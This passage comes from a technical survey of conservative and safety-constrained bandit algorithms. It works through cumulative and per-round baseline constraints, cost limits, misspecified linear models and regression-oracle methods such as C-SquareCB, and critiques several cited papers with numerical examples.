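| Rounds | Possible shortfall from noise | Permitted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 5 |
| 600 | 30.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 500 |

So even a company that never experiments can count on receiving 90% of its expected revenue only from about round 600. The formula is somewhat cautious, since a normal approximation for this page gives about round 270. By both estimates, the waiting time grows with the square of 1/α, and with α = 0.01 the formula gives about 60,000 rounds.

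The 95% guarantee applies to a single round chosen in advance. No algorithm can ensure that the total reward received stays above the limit in every round, because the first visitor yields no reward half the time and the limit after one round is 0.45.

Wu and colleagues initially state their constraint in a way that avoids this problem, by comparing the learner's rewards with those the default arm would have produced in the same rounds. A company that always shows its current page then satisfies the constraint whatever its visitors do. But a learner that shows someone a new page cannot observe what that person would have paid on the old one. To guarantee the rewards received, Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the default arm's reward is fixed and known.

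### GenCB: assume that the next trial pays nothing

Du and colleagues make the same assumption. Their example is an investor who can always leave money in a bank deposit while trying out stocks. The rewards of the other arms are random but lie between 0 and 1. Their method, GenCB, turns any ordinary bandit algorithm into a conservative one. Before round t it checks whether

rewards received from new arms + μ₀·(number of default rounds) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t.

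The right-hand side includes round t, while the left-hand side includes only earlier rounds. The test therefore checks whether the total would still be high enough if the next trial gave zero reward. If so, the ordinary algorithm picks a new arm. Otherwise, the learner plays the default arm.

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first trial takes place in round 10, as with Conservative UCB. If it yields a reward of 1, the total reward rises to 5.5, which is enough to allow trials in rounds 11 and 12 even if the one in round 11 yields 0. If the trial in round 10 yields 0, the budget returns to zero and the learner needs nine more default rounds before the next trial.

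The safety test uses no confidence interval, so the constraint holds even if the model of the rewards is wrong. Unlike CLUCB2's martingale test, it also needs no margin for noise. The guarantee therefore requires few plays of the default arm, even though it sounds stronger. With a single new arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, GenCB plays the default arm about 22 times on average, however long the run. Conservative UCB, with δ = 0.01 and its intervals fitted to σ = 1/2, plays it about 320 times in a run where the observed averages equal the true means.

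### Why the fallback rounds stop, and when they do not

Du and colleagues state that if the ordinary algorithm has expected regret of at most B(T), GenCB's expected regret is at most

B(T) + C·Δ₀,

where Δ₀ is the gap between the best arm and the default arm and C does not depend on T. The proof looks at the last fallback round. Suppose N default rounds and m trials came before it. The failed test, rearranged, gives

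αμ₀N < (regret of the m trials) + (bad luck in the m trials) − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)·m + (1 − α)μ₀.

As in the proof for CLUCB, the margin (Δ₀ + αμ₀)·m eventually outweighs the other terms, which limits N however long the run is. For UCB on separate arms, the resulting extra regret is of order

H·Δ₀/(αμ₀·(Δ₀ + αμ₀)),

up to squared logarithms of the problem's constants, where H is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the arms worse than the best one. Wu and colleagues' lower bound applies here too, as Du and colleagues point out.

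The general theorem is too broad as stated. B(T) bounds the expected regret at a time fixed in advance, but the last fallback round tends to follow a run of poor results. An algorithm that in rare cases plays a bad arm for a very long stretch can have expected regret of order √T and still need more and more fallback rounds as T grows. The theorem therefore also needs a bound on the base algorithm's regret at such data-dependent times.

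The theorem also assumes that some new arm beats the default, because GenCB's base algorithm chooses only among the new arms. If the only new arm has a mean of 0.4, the learner eventually plays it in half of all rounds, and the company loses the full 10% forever. Letting the base algorithm choose the default arm too, as Conservative UCB does, removes this problem.

Du and colleagues ran experiments with rewards of 0 or 1, a default arm with a mean reward of 0.7, and between 24 and 144 new arms with means spread evenly from 0.8 to 0.2. They set α between 0.05 and 0.15 and ran each algorithm 50 times. At the start, unconstrained UCB's reward fell below the required minimum. GenCB's reward stayed close to the minimum or above it, and its extra regret compared with UCB stopped growing. Conservative UCB played the default arm more often and had clearly higher regret. The results were similar for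 linear rewards with five to nine features.

Du and colleagues also apply GenCB to choices that combine several items, such as a list of recommendations. GenCB's extra regret does not depend on T, which they present as an improvement over an earlier algorithm whose extra regret grows with the logarithm of T. However, the other factors matter more for any realistic number of rounds. With five features, ten items and a million rounds, the main factor is (10 + 5)² = 225 for GenCB and about 19 for the earlier algorithm, ignoring constants and a further squared logarithm in GenCB's bound.

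### What certainty requires

According to Du and colleagues, the default arm's reward may also vary within a known range, as long as the lower end is positive. The width of that range matters because, to guarantee 90% of what the baseline would have received, the learner has to assume that everyone who saw a new page would have produced the highest possible reward on the current one. With a range of 0.45 to 0.55, a trial must bring in 0.495 on average to avoid using up budget, and a page with a mean of 0.6 exceeds that. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, a trial must bring in 0.72. The page with a mean of 0.6 then uses up budget every time, although it is better than the current page, and the learner keeps returning to the default forever.

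The new arms' rewards need a lower limit too. Normally distributed rewards have none, so a single trial can use up any budget. The probability may be tiny, but it is never zero, so a learner can satisfy the constraint with certainty only by never exploring.

Accepting a small risk of violating the constraint makes exploration possible again. If σ = 0.5 and the new arm's mean is at least 0, its reward falls below −1.86 with probability at most 0.001. After 47 default rounds, the budget covers a reward that low. For a guarantee over the whole run, the total risk across all trials must stay below δ, so the reserve must grow with the number of trials, though only slowly.

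*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) drops the safe default. The learner starts with capital B, receives rewards between −1 and 1, and must stop as soon as the capital is gone. This setting is meant for investors and for medical trials that an ethics committee would halt. Suppose every arm pays either +1 or −1 and the best one wins 60% of the time. A learner that starts with B = 5 and always plays the best arm has a 1% chance of losing its first five rounds and a 13% chance of ever going bankrupt. With B = 20, the risk of bankruptcy falls to 0.03%.

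Riou and colleagues prove that for a fixed B, no policy can have regret that grows more slowly than T on every problem when regret includes rewards lost through bankruptcy. They instead look for policies that cannot be improved on one problem without getting worse on another. They also note that conservative bandits do not fit their applications, because Wu and colleagues rely on a safe arm and a patient in a trial may have none.

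### Rewards set by an adversary

GenCB's safety test first appeared in a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues, who used it for rewards set by an adversary. The adversary may choose any rewards between 0 and 1 for the new arms, but cannot predict the learner's random choices. The default arm always gives a reward of μ₀. The test uses only rewards already received, so the constraint holds with certainty in this setting too.

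The regret bound is weaker. Suppose the ordinary algorithm's regret after t rounds is at most R_t with high probability. Wu and colleagues show that the conservative version's regret after n rounds is then at most R_n + t₀, where t₀ is the last round in which αμ₀t ≤ R_t + μ₀. If R_t is about √(Kt), t₀ is about K/(αμ₀)². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 1,600 for four new arms, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, while the corresponding term in the stochastic case, K/(αμ₀), is 80. With the printed constants and δ = 0.01, the adversarial bound is uninformative until the run exceeds 200 million rounds.

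The difference comes from the regret in each fallback round. With fixed means, a learner may also need about K/(αμ₀)² fallback rounds when the default arm is nearly the best, but each of them then adds very little regret. An adversary could give another arm a reward of 1 in exactly those rounds, so the proof assumes the maximum regret of 1 for every round up to t₀.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the higher penalty is due to a weakness in their algorithm or analysis, or is unavoidable with adversarial rewards. They point out that an algorithm by Lattimore achieves much lower regret against an adversary but does not maintain the constraint throughout the run.

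More recent adversarial results protect a different quantity, so they leave the question open. Müller and colleagues, for example, limit only the expected loss relative to the baseline. They apply their method to games such as rock–paper–scissors, where playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Their learner can still win an amount proportional to T against an opponent who plays badly. But actual winnings can differ widely from their expected value. At a dollar a round, someone who plays the three moves at random for 10,000 rounds typically finishes about 80 dollars above or below zero.

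### Penalising variability

Some investors would accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller fluctuations. Du and colleagues therefore also study a version in which each arm has the score

ρ·(mean reward) − (variance of the reward),

where ρ sets the weight of the mean. The learner's own score uses the average and the variance of all the rewards it has received. Switching between arms therefore counts as variability even if each arm is perfectly steady. A learner that alternates between arms paying exactly 0.5 and 0.9 has a variance of 0.04. The constraint requires the learner's score to stay at or above (1 − α) times the default arm's score, ρμ₀, in every round.

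The MV-CUCB algorithm plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its score whenever a pessimistic test allows it. The theorem requires αρμ₀ > 2 so that default rounds add to the budget despite the variance they may cause. For μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, ρ must exceed 40. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so at ρ = 40 an advantage of 0.00625 in the mean is enough to offset any possible difference in variance. The guarantee therefore covers only investors who hardly care about variability.

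The condition could be weaker. A default reward of 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to the sum of squared deviations, so ρ > 5 would be enough for default rounds to build up the budget. One of the three values of ρ that Du and colleagues list, ρ = 10, fails the theorem's condition for every α they used. In the simulations, MV-CUCB followed the baseline closely at first and ended with a constant amount of extra regret.

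### Actions that change the size of the noise

A higher dose of a drug may make a patient's response less predictable as well as stronger. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, model this with an action a between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the mean cost and its noise:

cost = g(a)·(c + ξ).

Here c is the patient's mean cost at full dose, such as toxicity, and ξ is sub-Gaussian noise of scale κ. The known function g rises from 0 to 1, and the reward has the same form. There is no baseline policy. Instead, in each round the realised cost must stay below a fixed limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A dose meets this requirement if

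g(a)·(c + κ√(2·log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

If c = κ = τ = 0.5, a limit on the expected cost would permit the full dose, and with normal noise the realised cost would then exceed the limit half the time. With δ = 0.05, the formula permits only g(a) ≤ 0.29. The 5% applies to each round separately, so this still allows about 500 violations in 10,000 rounds. Requiring 95% confidence for all 10,000 rounds together would lower the limit on g(a) to 0.17.

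Because c is unknown, the learner uses a pessimistic estimate of the cost and an optimistic estimate of the reward, both linear in the patient's features. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best policy that obeys the same limit. In simulations, their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while a method that limits only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%.

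The model makes learning safely easier than it may be in practice. Since the learner knows g, it can divide each observed cost by g(a) to recover c + ξ, so it learns as much from a tiny dose as from a full one. Errors in a blood test do not shrink with the dose, so dividing by a small g(a) would magnify them. The experiment on real data used batteries instead of patients, with the current as the dose and the temperature as the cost. Its mean rewards and costs came from a linear model fitted to the measurements.

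### Decisions based on a forecast

A farmer chooses a crop before knowing the season's weather. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts CLUCB to cases like this, where the learner sees only a probability distribution over contexts. It replaces each action's feature vector with its average under that distribution and otherwise keeps CLUCB's safety test.

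However, they state the constraint for the weather that actually occurs, and the test does not ensure that this constraint holds. Suppose a new crop earns 1 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, the forecast gives each a probability of one half, and the farmer's usual crop always earns 0.5. Even if the learner knows these numbers exactly, the new crop passes the test in the first year, because its forecast average of 0.5 exceeds the required 0.45. If that season is dry, the crop earns 0 and breaks the constraint. The test can support a constraint on forecast averages, but a constraint on realised seasons needs an additional margin for forecast errors, just as a constraint on received rewards needs one for noise.

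Lin and colleagues describe the regret caused by not knowing the weather as a constant, but their lemma gives a term of order √T, and their lower bound on the number of fallback rounds cannot reduce it to a constant. The overall regret rate still holds because the ordinary regret of linear UCB is at least as large as this term.

The experiment used a model fitted to 2,158 maize yields from 22 locations, with 24 varieties to choose from. Regret was lowest without a constraint, higher for CLUCB with known weather, and highest with forecasts. The paper reports only regret, so it does not show how often bad weather pushed the farmer below the limit.

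### Protecting a different metric from the one being improved

In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) worked on a problem at Facebook where improving one measure could harm another. Uploading a video at higher quality takes longer and is more likely to fail. The company wanted to raise quality without making uploads less reliable than under its existing policy.

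Fallback rounds may never end when the constraint protects something other than the reward. The usual argument that they end relies on the best arm adding to the budget, which it does when the constraint protects the reward. But if the learner seeks higher video quality and the constraint protects upload reliability, better quality adds nothing to the budget. Suppose the existing policy succeeds in 95% of uploads, a higher quality succeeds in 80%, and α = 0.1. The required average is 85.5%, so each high-quality upload uses up 0.055 of the budget and each upload under the old policy adds 0.095. The learner can therefore use the high setting for at most 63% of uploads and must return to the old policy indefinitely.

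Such a mixture could also concentrate the failures on certain users, such as those who upload high-resolution videos. Daulton and colleagues therefore apply the limit to every upload. In each round, their algorithm draws one plausible model at random, as in Thompson sampling. It discards every action whose reliability under that model is below (1 − α) times the baseline's, then picks the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. The sampled model can overstate an action's reliability, and Daulton and colleagues do not prove that the constraint holds.

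Simulations with 100 arms compared the Thompson sampling algorithm with two adaptations of a conservative linear method by Kazerouni and colleagues. The adaptation that limited only the running total violated the per-action limit in more than 40% of rounds for the larger values of α. The one that checked each action never violated it but hardly departed from the baseline. The Thompson sampling algorithm had far lower regret than the baseline and occasionally violated the limit, mostly early on.

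Daulton and colleagues then applied it to a Facebook service that handled millions of uploads a day, with four quality levels to choose from. They used A/B tests to find good values for α and for the rewards assigned to each quality level. Every policy based on ordinary Thompson sampling reduced reliability, while many settings of the constrained version improved both reliability and quality. The constraint did not guarantee reliability during the search, and some of the settings they tried on live traffic made uploads less reliable.

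## Requiring safety in every single round

Suppose a hospital's existing treatment cures 60% of patients. With α = 0.1, a learner must then cure at least 54% on average. The learner finds a treatment that cures 70% and gives it to 1,000 patients, which adds 160 to the budget. It can then give 296 patients a treatment that cures nobody and still satisfy the baseline constraint in every round. The earlier cures don't help those 296 patients. The same exchange is harmless for Zonlex, because an extra dollar from one visitor makes up for a dollar lost on another.

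The hospital needs a per-round constraint, which papers call stage-wise:

μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ(b_t) for every round t.

Adding up these inequalities gives the cumulative baseline constraint, so a learner that satisfies the per-round constraint also satisfies the cumulative one. But with α = 0.1, a learner that plays the default arm for nine rounds and then plays an arm whose mean reward is zero satisfies the cumulative constraint and breaks the per-round one. The per-round constraint applies only to mean rewards, so every patient gets a treatment with at least a 54% cure rate, but some patients will not recover.

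Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, introduced this constraint with clinical trials in mind. Trials have long been a standard example in bandit theory, but the paper quotes a 2015 survey that found nobody had applied the theory to an actual trial. Khezeli and Bitar suggest that a safety guarantee for each patient could help change this.

### Why separate arms are out of reach

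Under the per-round constraint, the learner cannot use reward saved in earlier rounds to offset the risk of trying a new arm. An untried arm might earn nothing, and the lower end of its confidence interval stays at zero however often the learner plays the default arm, so the untried arm never passes the safety test. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, conclude that the problem has no solution when arms reveal nothing about each other. The learner has to play the default arm forever, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

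Exploration becomes possible under a weaker constraint, which applies to performance averaged over the learner's own random choice. For α = 0.1, a learner can satisfy it as in an A/B test, by picking a new arm with probability 1/10 and the baseline otherwise. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm adjusts these probabilities as it learns by solving a linear program in each round. In a hospital, every patient would at first have a one-in-ten chance of receiving an untested treatment, and those who received it would bear the full risk.

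### A small step away from the baseline

Linear rewards allow a gentler experiment if the learner can adjust its actions continuously. Zonlex's current page gives half its space to discounts and half to reviews, and earns 50 cents per visit. Suppose the company knows only that a page with nothing but discounts cannot earn less than zero. A mixture of 90% current page and 10% discount page has 55% discounts and 45% reviews, and its mean reward is

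0.9·0.50 + 0.1·θ₁,

where θ₁ is the unknown mean of the discount page. This is at least 45 cents whatever θ₁ is. With the true value of 40 cents, the mixture earns 49. The 4 cents above 45 are a tenth of θ₁, so the company learns what a pure discount page would earn without showing it to anyone.

Learning θ₁ from the mixture is slow, because an error of 1 cent in the mixture's estimated average becomes an error of 10 cents in θ₁. To estimate θ₁ to within 5 cents, with σ = 1/2 and a failure probability of 5% in each direction, Zonlex would need about 600 visits to the pure discount page but 60,000 to the mixture. In general, a mixture with weight ρ on the new action needs 1/ρ² times as many observations as the new action alone.

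Often the learner has less information about the worst case. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, mix the baseline action x_b with a random vector ζ of length 1:

x = (1 − ρ)·x_b + ρζ.

If θ* has length at most B, then ζ earns at least −B. Let r_b be the baseline's mean reward. The mixture is safe if

(1 − ρ)·r_b − ρB ≥ (1 − α)·r_b, which means ρ ≤ α·r_b/(r_b + B).

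For r_b = 0.5, B = 1 and α = 0.2, the largest safe weight is 0.067. The random vector points in a different direction each time, so the learner gradually collects data about all the features.

The method requires the in-between actions to be available. It would not work for a company with ten finished page designs, which has no page that is 93% one design and 7% another. Pacchiano and colleagues require a star-convex action set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment from the safe action to every other action. All convex sets qualify, as do some non-convex ones. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) gives the example of several drugs, each available at any dose. This set is star-convex even if the doctor cannot combine drugs, because the lines all meet at a dose of zero. Moradipari and colleagues require a convex set that contains every vector of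 length up to 1, which is a stronger condition and ensures that ζ is always an available action.

A small step can be safe even if rewards are not linear, as long as they cannot fall faster than a known rate as the action changes. The safety of the larger steps that follow depends on the linear model. CLUCB2 limits the damage from a wrong model by checking the rewards received, but under a per-round constraint such a check comes too late to protect a patient already treated.

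### From small steps to the best action

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm is called Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE). It assumes that the available actions form an ellipsoid, such as a disk, and that the learner knows a lower limit on the baseline's mean reward. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates θ* by regularised least squares and finds the action that would be best if the estimate were exact.
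2. It plays this action if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the required reward and the data cover every direction well enough. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix V, which measures the data in the least explored direction, must be at least c√t for some chosen constant c.
3. Otherwise, it mixes a safe action with a random one. The safe action is the one with the highest lower end, provided that this is at least the baseline's guaranteed reward. If not, the algorithm uses the baseline action.

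The disk in Khezeli and Bitar's simulation has radius 1, so two actions are at most 2 apart and, with B = 1, their rewards differ by at most 2. The baseline earns 2.24, and the learner is allowed to fall short of that by 20%, or 0.448. The largest safe weight is therefore 0.448/2 = 0.224.

Khezeli and Bitar prove that SEGE's expected regret is at most of order √T·log T. The eigenvalue rule leads to exploration in on the order of √T rounds, each of which adds at most a constant to the regret. With the simulation's settings, about 20√t exploration rounds satisfy the rule, or 2,000 in the first 10,000 rounds. In the remaining rounds, the loss is proportional to the square of the estimation error, because the edge of an ellipsoid is smoothly curved and the reward hardly changes near the best point. These squared errors add up to order √T·log T.

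In 250 simulated runs, SEGE always satisfied the per-round constraint. CLUCB, which enforces only the cumulative constraint, violated the per-round constraint early on. But SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first.

Moradipari and colleagues reduced the number of fallback rounds from order √T to order log T. Their main algorithm, SCLTS, uses Thompson sampling but chooses only among actions whose lower end reaches (1 − α)·r_b. It falls back on the perturbed baseline action if no action passes this test or if the smallest eigenvalue of V is below

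(2Dβ/(Δ_l + αr_b))².

Here D is the maximum length of an action, β is the size of the confidence ellipsoid and Δ_l is the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline. The best action's mean is at least Δ_l + αr_b above the required reward, and its lower confidence bound is at most 2βD/√λ below that mean, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue. So if the ellipsoid contains θ*, the best action is certain to pass the safety test once λ reaches the threshold. β² grows only logarithmically, so the exploration the algorithm needs does too.

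Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order d√(dT) for SCLTS and d√T for a version based on upper confidence bounds, which are the usual rates without a constraint. However, the bound on the number of fallback rounds grows quickly as α shrinks. It grows like 1/α² if the baseline is clearly worse than the best action, and like 1/α⁴ if Δ_l is zero. The corresponding bounds for CLUCB grow like 1/α and 1/α². The difference comes from the small steps, which provide little information when ρ is small.

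If the learner does not know the baseline's reward, it can compare each action with the highest plausible value of that reward. This multiplies the leading term of the bound by less than four. Moradipari and colleagues also adapt SCLTS to protect a quantity other than the reward, but they assume that the action with the highest reward does at least as well as the baseline on that quantity. The video uploads that Daulton and colleagues studied would not satisfy this assumption, because higher quality made them less reliable.

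In simulations with two features and α = 0.2, SCLTS had lower regret than SEGE, and its regret varied much less from problem to problem. In one example, the baseline earned 0.5 and the required reward was 0.4. SCLTS earned about 0.475 at first and more later, and stayed above 0.4 for the first 3,000 rounds. The algorithm as printed cannot produce these results. With the stated settings, the eigenvalue threshold is at least 69, and each perturbed baseline action adds only about 0.002 in the least explored direction, so SCLTS would need more than 30,000 fallback rounds before trying anything else. The simulation apparently used a looser rule, which does not affect safety because safety depends only on the test of the lower end.

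Later work uses the same perturbation to learn from several sources at once, as in the multi-task method of Lin and Moothedath. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, N learners all play the same action and exchange observations with their neighbours in a network. Averaging these observations reduces the noise, and the regret from fallback rounds is of order log T/N, up to a factor for communication. In the simulations, ten learners had about a third of the estimation error of a single learner after 1,000 rounds, as the theory predicts. Increasing the number of learners from 100 to 1,000 reduced the error by only 7%.

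### A fixed limit on a separate cost

A drug that relieves symptoms may also have side effects, and the hospital may want to keep the expected side effects below a fixed level τ for every patient, regardless of how its existing treatment performs. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) is an early paper on such limits. Pacchiano and colleagues study a version in which reward and cost are both linear in the action's features, each with its own unknown weights. The learner knows one safe action, with cost c₀ below τ, which serves as the baseline. Without it, the learner could not guarantee meeting the limit in the first round.

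A cost limit is harder to learn under than a baseline constraint. The best action always exceeds the baseline constraint's required reward by some margin, so the learner eventually recognises it as safe. Under a cost limit, the best permitted action often costs exactly τ, and the learner can never be certain that it is safe. It has to stop somewhere on the line between the safe action and the best one. If the highest plausible cost of the best action is τ + u, the learner can go a fraction

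γ = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + u)

of the way. For u = 0.05, this is two thirds if the safe action is 0.1 below the limit and one sixth if it is 0.01 below.

The learner loses some reward in this way in every round, so the safe action's margin multiplies the regret. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a safe action with mean reward r₀, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a bound of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T,

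up to logarithmic factors. With r₀ = 0.5, the factor in front is 6 for a margin of 0.1 and 51 for a margin of 0.01.

Algorithms of this kind often solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round. Gangrade and Saligrama propose a faster one, S-COLTS. It adds random noise to the estimated weights of the reward and of every cost, and finds the best action under these altered estimates. It then moves that action towards the safe one until the highest plausible value of each cost is within its limit. The same random vector raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimates, which gives a constant probability that the truly best action appears permitted and at least as good as it really is. In theory, this probability would be much smaller if each cost had independent noise and there were many limits.

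S-COLTS never violated any of the nine cost limits in a test with nine features and 100 runs of 50,000 rounds each. It had slightly lower regret than an earlier Thompson sampling method and ran about five times faster. The safe action in this test was to do nothing, which had a known cost of zero.

Gangrade and Saligrama consider it unrealistic to assume, as Pacchiano and colleagues do, that a single action is safe in every context by a good margin. Penicillin, for example, is safe for most patients but dangerous for those with an allergy. A safe policy that chooses a suitable treatment for each patient would be a more natural starting point. But its margin would vary between patients, and the learner needs the margin to determine how far it can depart from the policy. Gangrade and Saligrama leave this problem open. The problem is less severe under a baseline constraint, because the permitted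 loss is αr_b, which the hospital can calculate if it knows how well its existing policy works for each kind of patient.

These limits apply to the expected cost. Limiting the side effects a patient actually suffers requires an extra margin for noise, as in the work of Dragazis and Pacchiano.

### Counting violations without offsetting them

A learner with no known safe action must risk some violations to learn which actions are permitted. Many algorithms for this case bound the sum of the differences between cost and limit, so rounds below the limit can again offset rounds above it. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, illustrate this with a cost that alternates between ε above the limit and ε below it. With ε = 0.1, the sum never exceeds 0.1, although the learner breaks the limit in 5,000 of 10,000 rounds. Pandit and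 colleagues instead add up only the amounts above the limit, which gives a cancellation-free violation of 500. Gangrade and Saligrama use the same kind of measure for two variants of their algorithm that need no safe action.

The algorithm of Pandit and colleagues scores each of K actions by its predicted loss plus a weight times its predicted cost, and usually picks an action with a low score. Earlier methods adjust this weight according to past violations, so they penalize cost less after a period of low cost. Pandit and colleagues instead recompute the weight from the current predictions in every round. The weight is zero if the predicted cost is within the limit, and otherwise just large enough to bring it down to the limit. They prove that the cancellation-free violation is at most of order √(KT) times a factor that depends on how hard the losses and costs are to predict. The average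 violation per round therefore approaches zero, but the total may keep growing.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated control problems. In one, the learner chose among six controllers to raise a drone to one metre. Fast controllers followed the target better but overshot it more, and the average overshoot had to stay below 1.75 cm. In the other, the learner chose among eight thermostat schedules for a building, with a limit on average daily discomfort. The algorithm's cancellation-free violation was six to nine times lower than that of two earlier methods. On the drone, it settled near the limit within 1,000 flights, while the earlier methods took about 10,000 because their weight on overshoot started at zero. The new algorithm also ended with lower regret, 57 against 88 and 94.

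The limit in these tests applied to an average over starting conditions, so a policy could exceed it on flights with a heavy payload and compensate by staying below it on others. Pandit and colleagues also give a version with a separate limit for each context, which assumes that every context has some choice of actions that stays below the limit by a known margin. Even in this version, the limit applies to the average over the learner's random choice of action, so a single flight can exceed it.

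## Rewards that are not linear

The linear algorithms are safe only if a single set of weights fits the mean reward of every action. Suppose Zonlex describes three versions of its page by a single feature, the share of space given to pictures. The shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the pages earn 20, 40 and 30 cents per visit. The second page is the baseline, so with α = 0.1 the learner must average at least 36 cents per visit.

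A weight of one dollar fits the first two pages exactly and predicts that the third earns a dollar. Suppose Zonlex has records of 1,000 visits to each of the first two pages. With λ = B = D = 1, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the lower end of the third page's confidence interval is 80 cents. CLUCB, the linear algorithm with a confidence ellipsoid, therefore shows the third page in the first round, although that page earns 6 cents less than the constraint requires.

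Later data correct the fit. If the observed averages equal the true means, CLUCB shows the third page to about 720 visitors in a row before the safety test fails. By then revenue is 43 dollars below the limit, and it recovers only after about 5,700 visits. A company that had already saved 137 dollars of budget, which takes about 3,400 visits to the baseline page, would have stayed above the limit throughout. So a wrong model does not always break the cumulative constraint, but the stated probability of safety no longer holds. Without savings, CLUCB violates the constraint in practically every run instead of at most 1% of them.

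The regret never stops growing either. A model with one positive weight always ranks the third page first, so CLUCB shows that page whenever the budget allows. In the long run, it shows it to two visitors in five and keeps losing the full 10%.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that every algorithm with the best possible regret on linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear model. Their proof starts from a linear problem with about √T poor arms. An algorithm with low regret must play at least one of these arms only a few times. If that arm were the best, the algorithm would rarely find out. They propose sampling a few arms, testing whether the rewards look linear, and switching to ordinary UCB if they do not. This works when most arms depart from the linear model, but a conservative learner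 would have to count the sampling against its allowed shortfall from the baseline.

Small departures from linearity do less harm. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a regret bound of order d√T + ε√d·T when every mean reward is within ε of the linear model. With d = 25 features and ε = 1 cent, the second term is 5 cents per visit, which is the entire loss that α = 0.1 allows if the baseline page earns 50 cents per visit.

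Adding features can correct the model. With a constant, the picture share and its square as features, the model fits all three pages exactly. Records from two pages then don't determine the third page's reward, so the safety test would reject the third page. But the designer has to know which features to add. In their 2025 paper on conservative contextual bandits, Deb and colleagues instead let the user choose almost any prediction method.

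### Regression oracles

Their bandit algorithms rely on an online regression oracle, a prediction method that they use as a black box. In each round, the oracle receives the features x of an action and predicts the action's cost ŷ. It then receives the actual cost y and updates. The papers use costs between 0 and 1, so lower numbers are better from here on.

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, measure the oracle against a class F of functions, such as all linear functions or all networks of a certain shape. The oracle's regret is its total squared error minus that of the best function in F, chosen in hindsight:

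Σ (ŷ_t − y_t)² − min over f in F of Σ (f(x_t) − y_t)² ≤ Reg(T).

Noise adds about equally to both sums, so Reg(T) can be small even when individual costs are unpredictable. Realizability is the assumption that one function in F gives the true mean cost of every action in every context. Under this assumption, the bound on Reg(T) also limits the total squared distance between the oracle's predictions and the true means, up to constants and with high probability.

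Foster and Rakhlin list what known methods achieve. The last column, which leaves out constants and logarithms, gives the regret of their bandit algorithm, SquareCB, with K actions:

| Class of functions | Reg(T) | Regret of SquareCB |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list F | 2·log of the number of functions | √(KT·log of the number of functions) |
| Linear, d features | d·log(T/d) | √(dKT) |
| Linear, very many features | √T | √K·T^(3/4) |

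Reg(T) covers only the total error on the actions played. The learner cannot tell from it which predictions are accurate, or how large the error is for an action it has never tried. As Pandit and colleagues note, a general oracle therefore does not supply the confidence sets that linear safe bandits rely on. Without an upper confidence bound on each action's reward, the learner needs another way to explore.

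### Inverse gap weighting

SquareCB chooses at random. It gives each action a probability that falls as its predicted cost rises above the lowest prediction, ŷ_min:

p_a = 1/(K + γ·(ŷ_a − ŷ_min)),

and the action with the lowest prediction gets the remaining probability. Foster and Rakhlin took this rule, inverse gap weighting, from a 1999 paper by Abe and Long on linear problems. The parameter γ sets how strongly the learner trusts the predictions. With three actions:

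| Predicted cost | γ = 0 | γ = 30 | γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0.8% |

Suppose γ = 30 and the third action's true loss is 0. The learner incurs extra loss by playing this action so rarely, but each play reveals a squared error of 0.36 in the oracle's prediction. The learner plays it once in fifteen rounds on average, which adds 0.024 per round to the oracle's expected total error. If that total cannot exceed 14, the oracle must correct the prediction within about 600 rounds.

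In general, whatever the true costs are, the expected regret in one round is at most

2K/γ + (γ/4)·(expected squared prediction error of the action played).

Summing over T rounds gives 2KT/γ + γ·Reg(T)/4, up to constants in the second term. Setting γ to about √(KT/Reg(T)) balances the two terms and gives regret of order √(KT·Reg(T)). The argument does not depend on the shape of the functions in F.

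### C-SquareCB: a safety test without a confidence set

C-SquareCB adds the cost version of the baseline constraint to SquareCB. It takes the baseline's expected costs as input and does the following in each round:

1. The oracle predicts the cost of every action, and the algorithm draws a candidate by inverse gap weighting.
2. It adds up the candidate's predicted cost, the predicted costs of the m earlier exploratory rounds and the known baseline costs of the fallback rounds. For each exploratory round it uses the average prediction over all actions, weighted by their probabilities in that round.
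3. It adds a safety margin of 16·√(m·(Reg(m) + log(4/δ))).
4. If the result is at most (1 + α) times the baseline's total cost, including the current round, it plays the candidate and updates the oracle. Otherwise it plays the baseline action and leaves the oracle unchanged.

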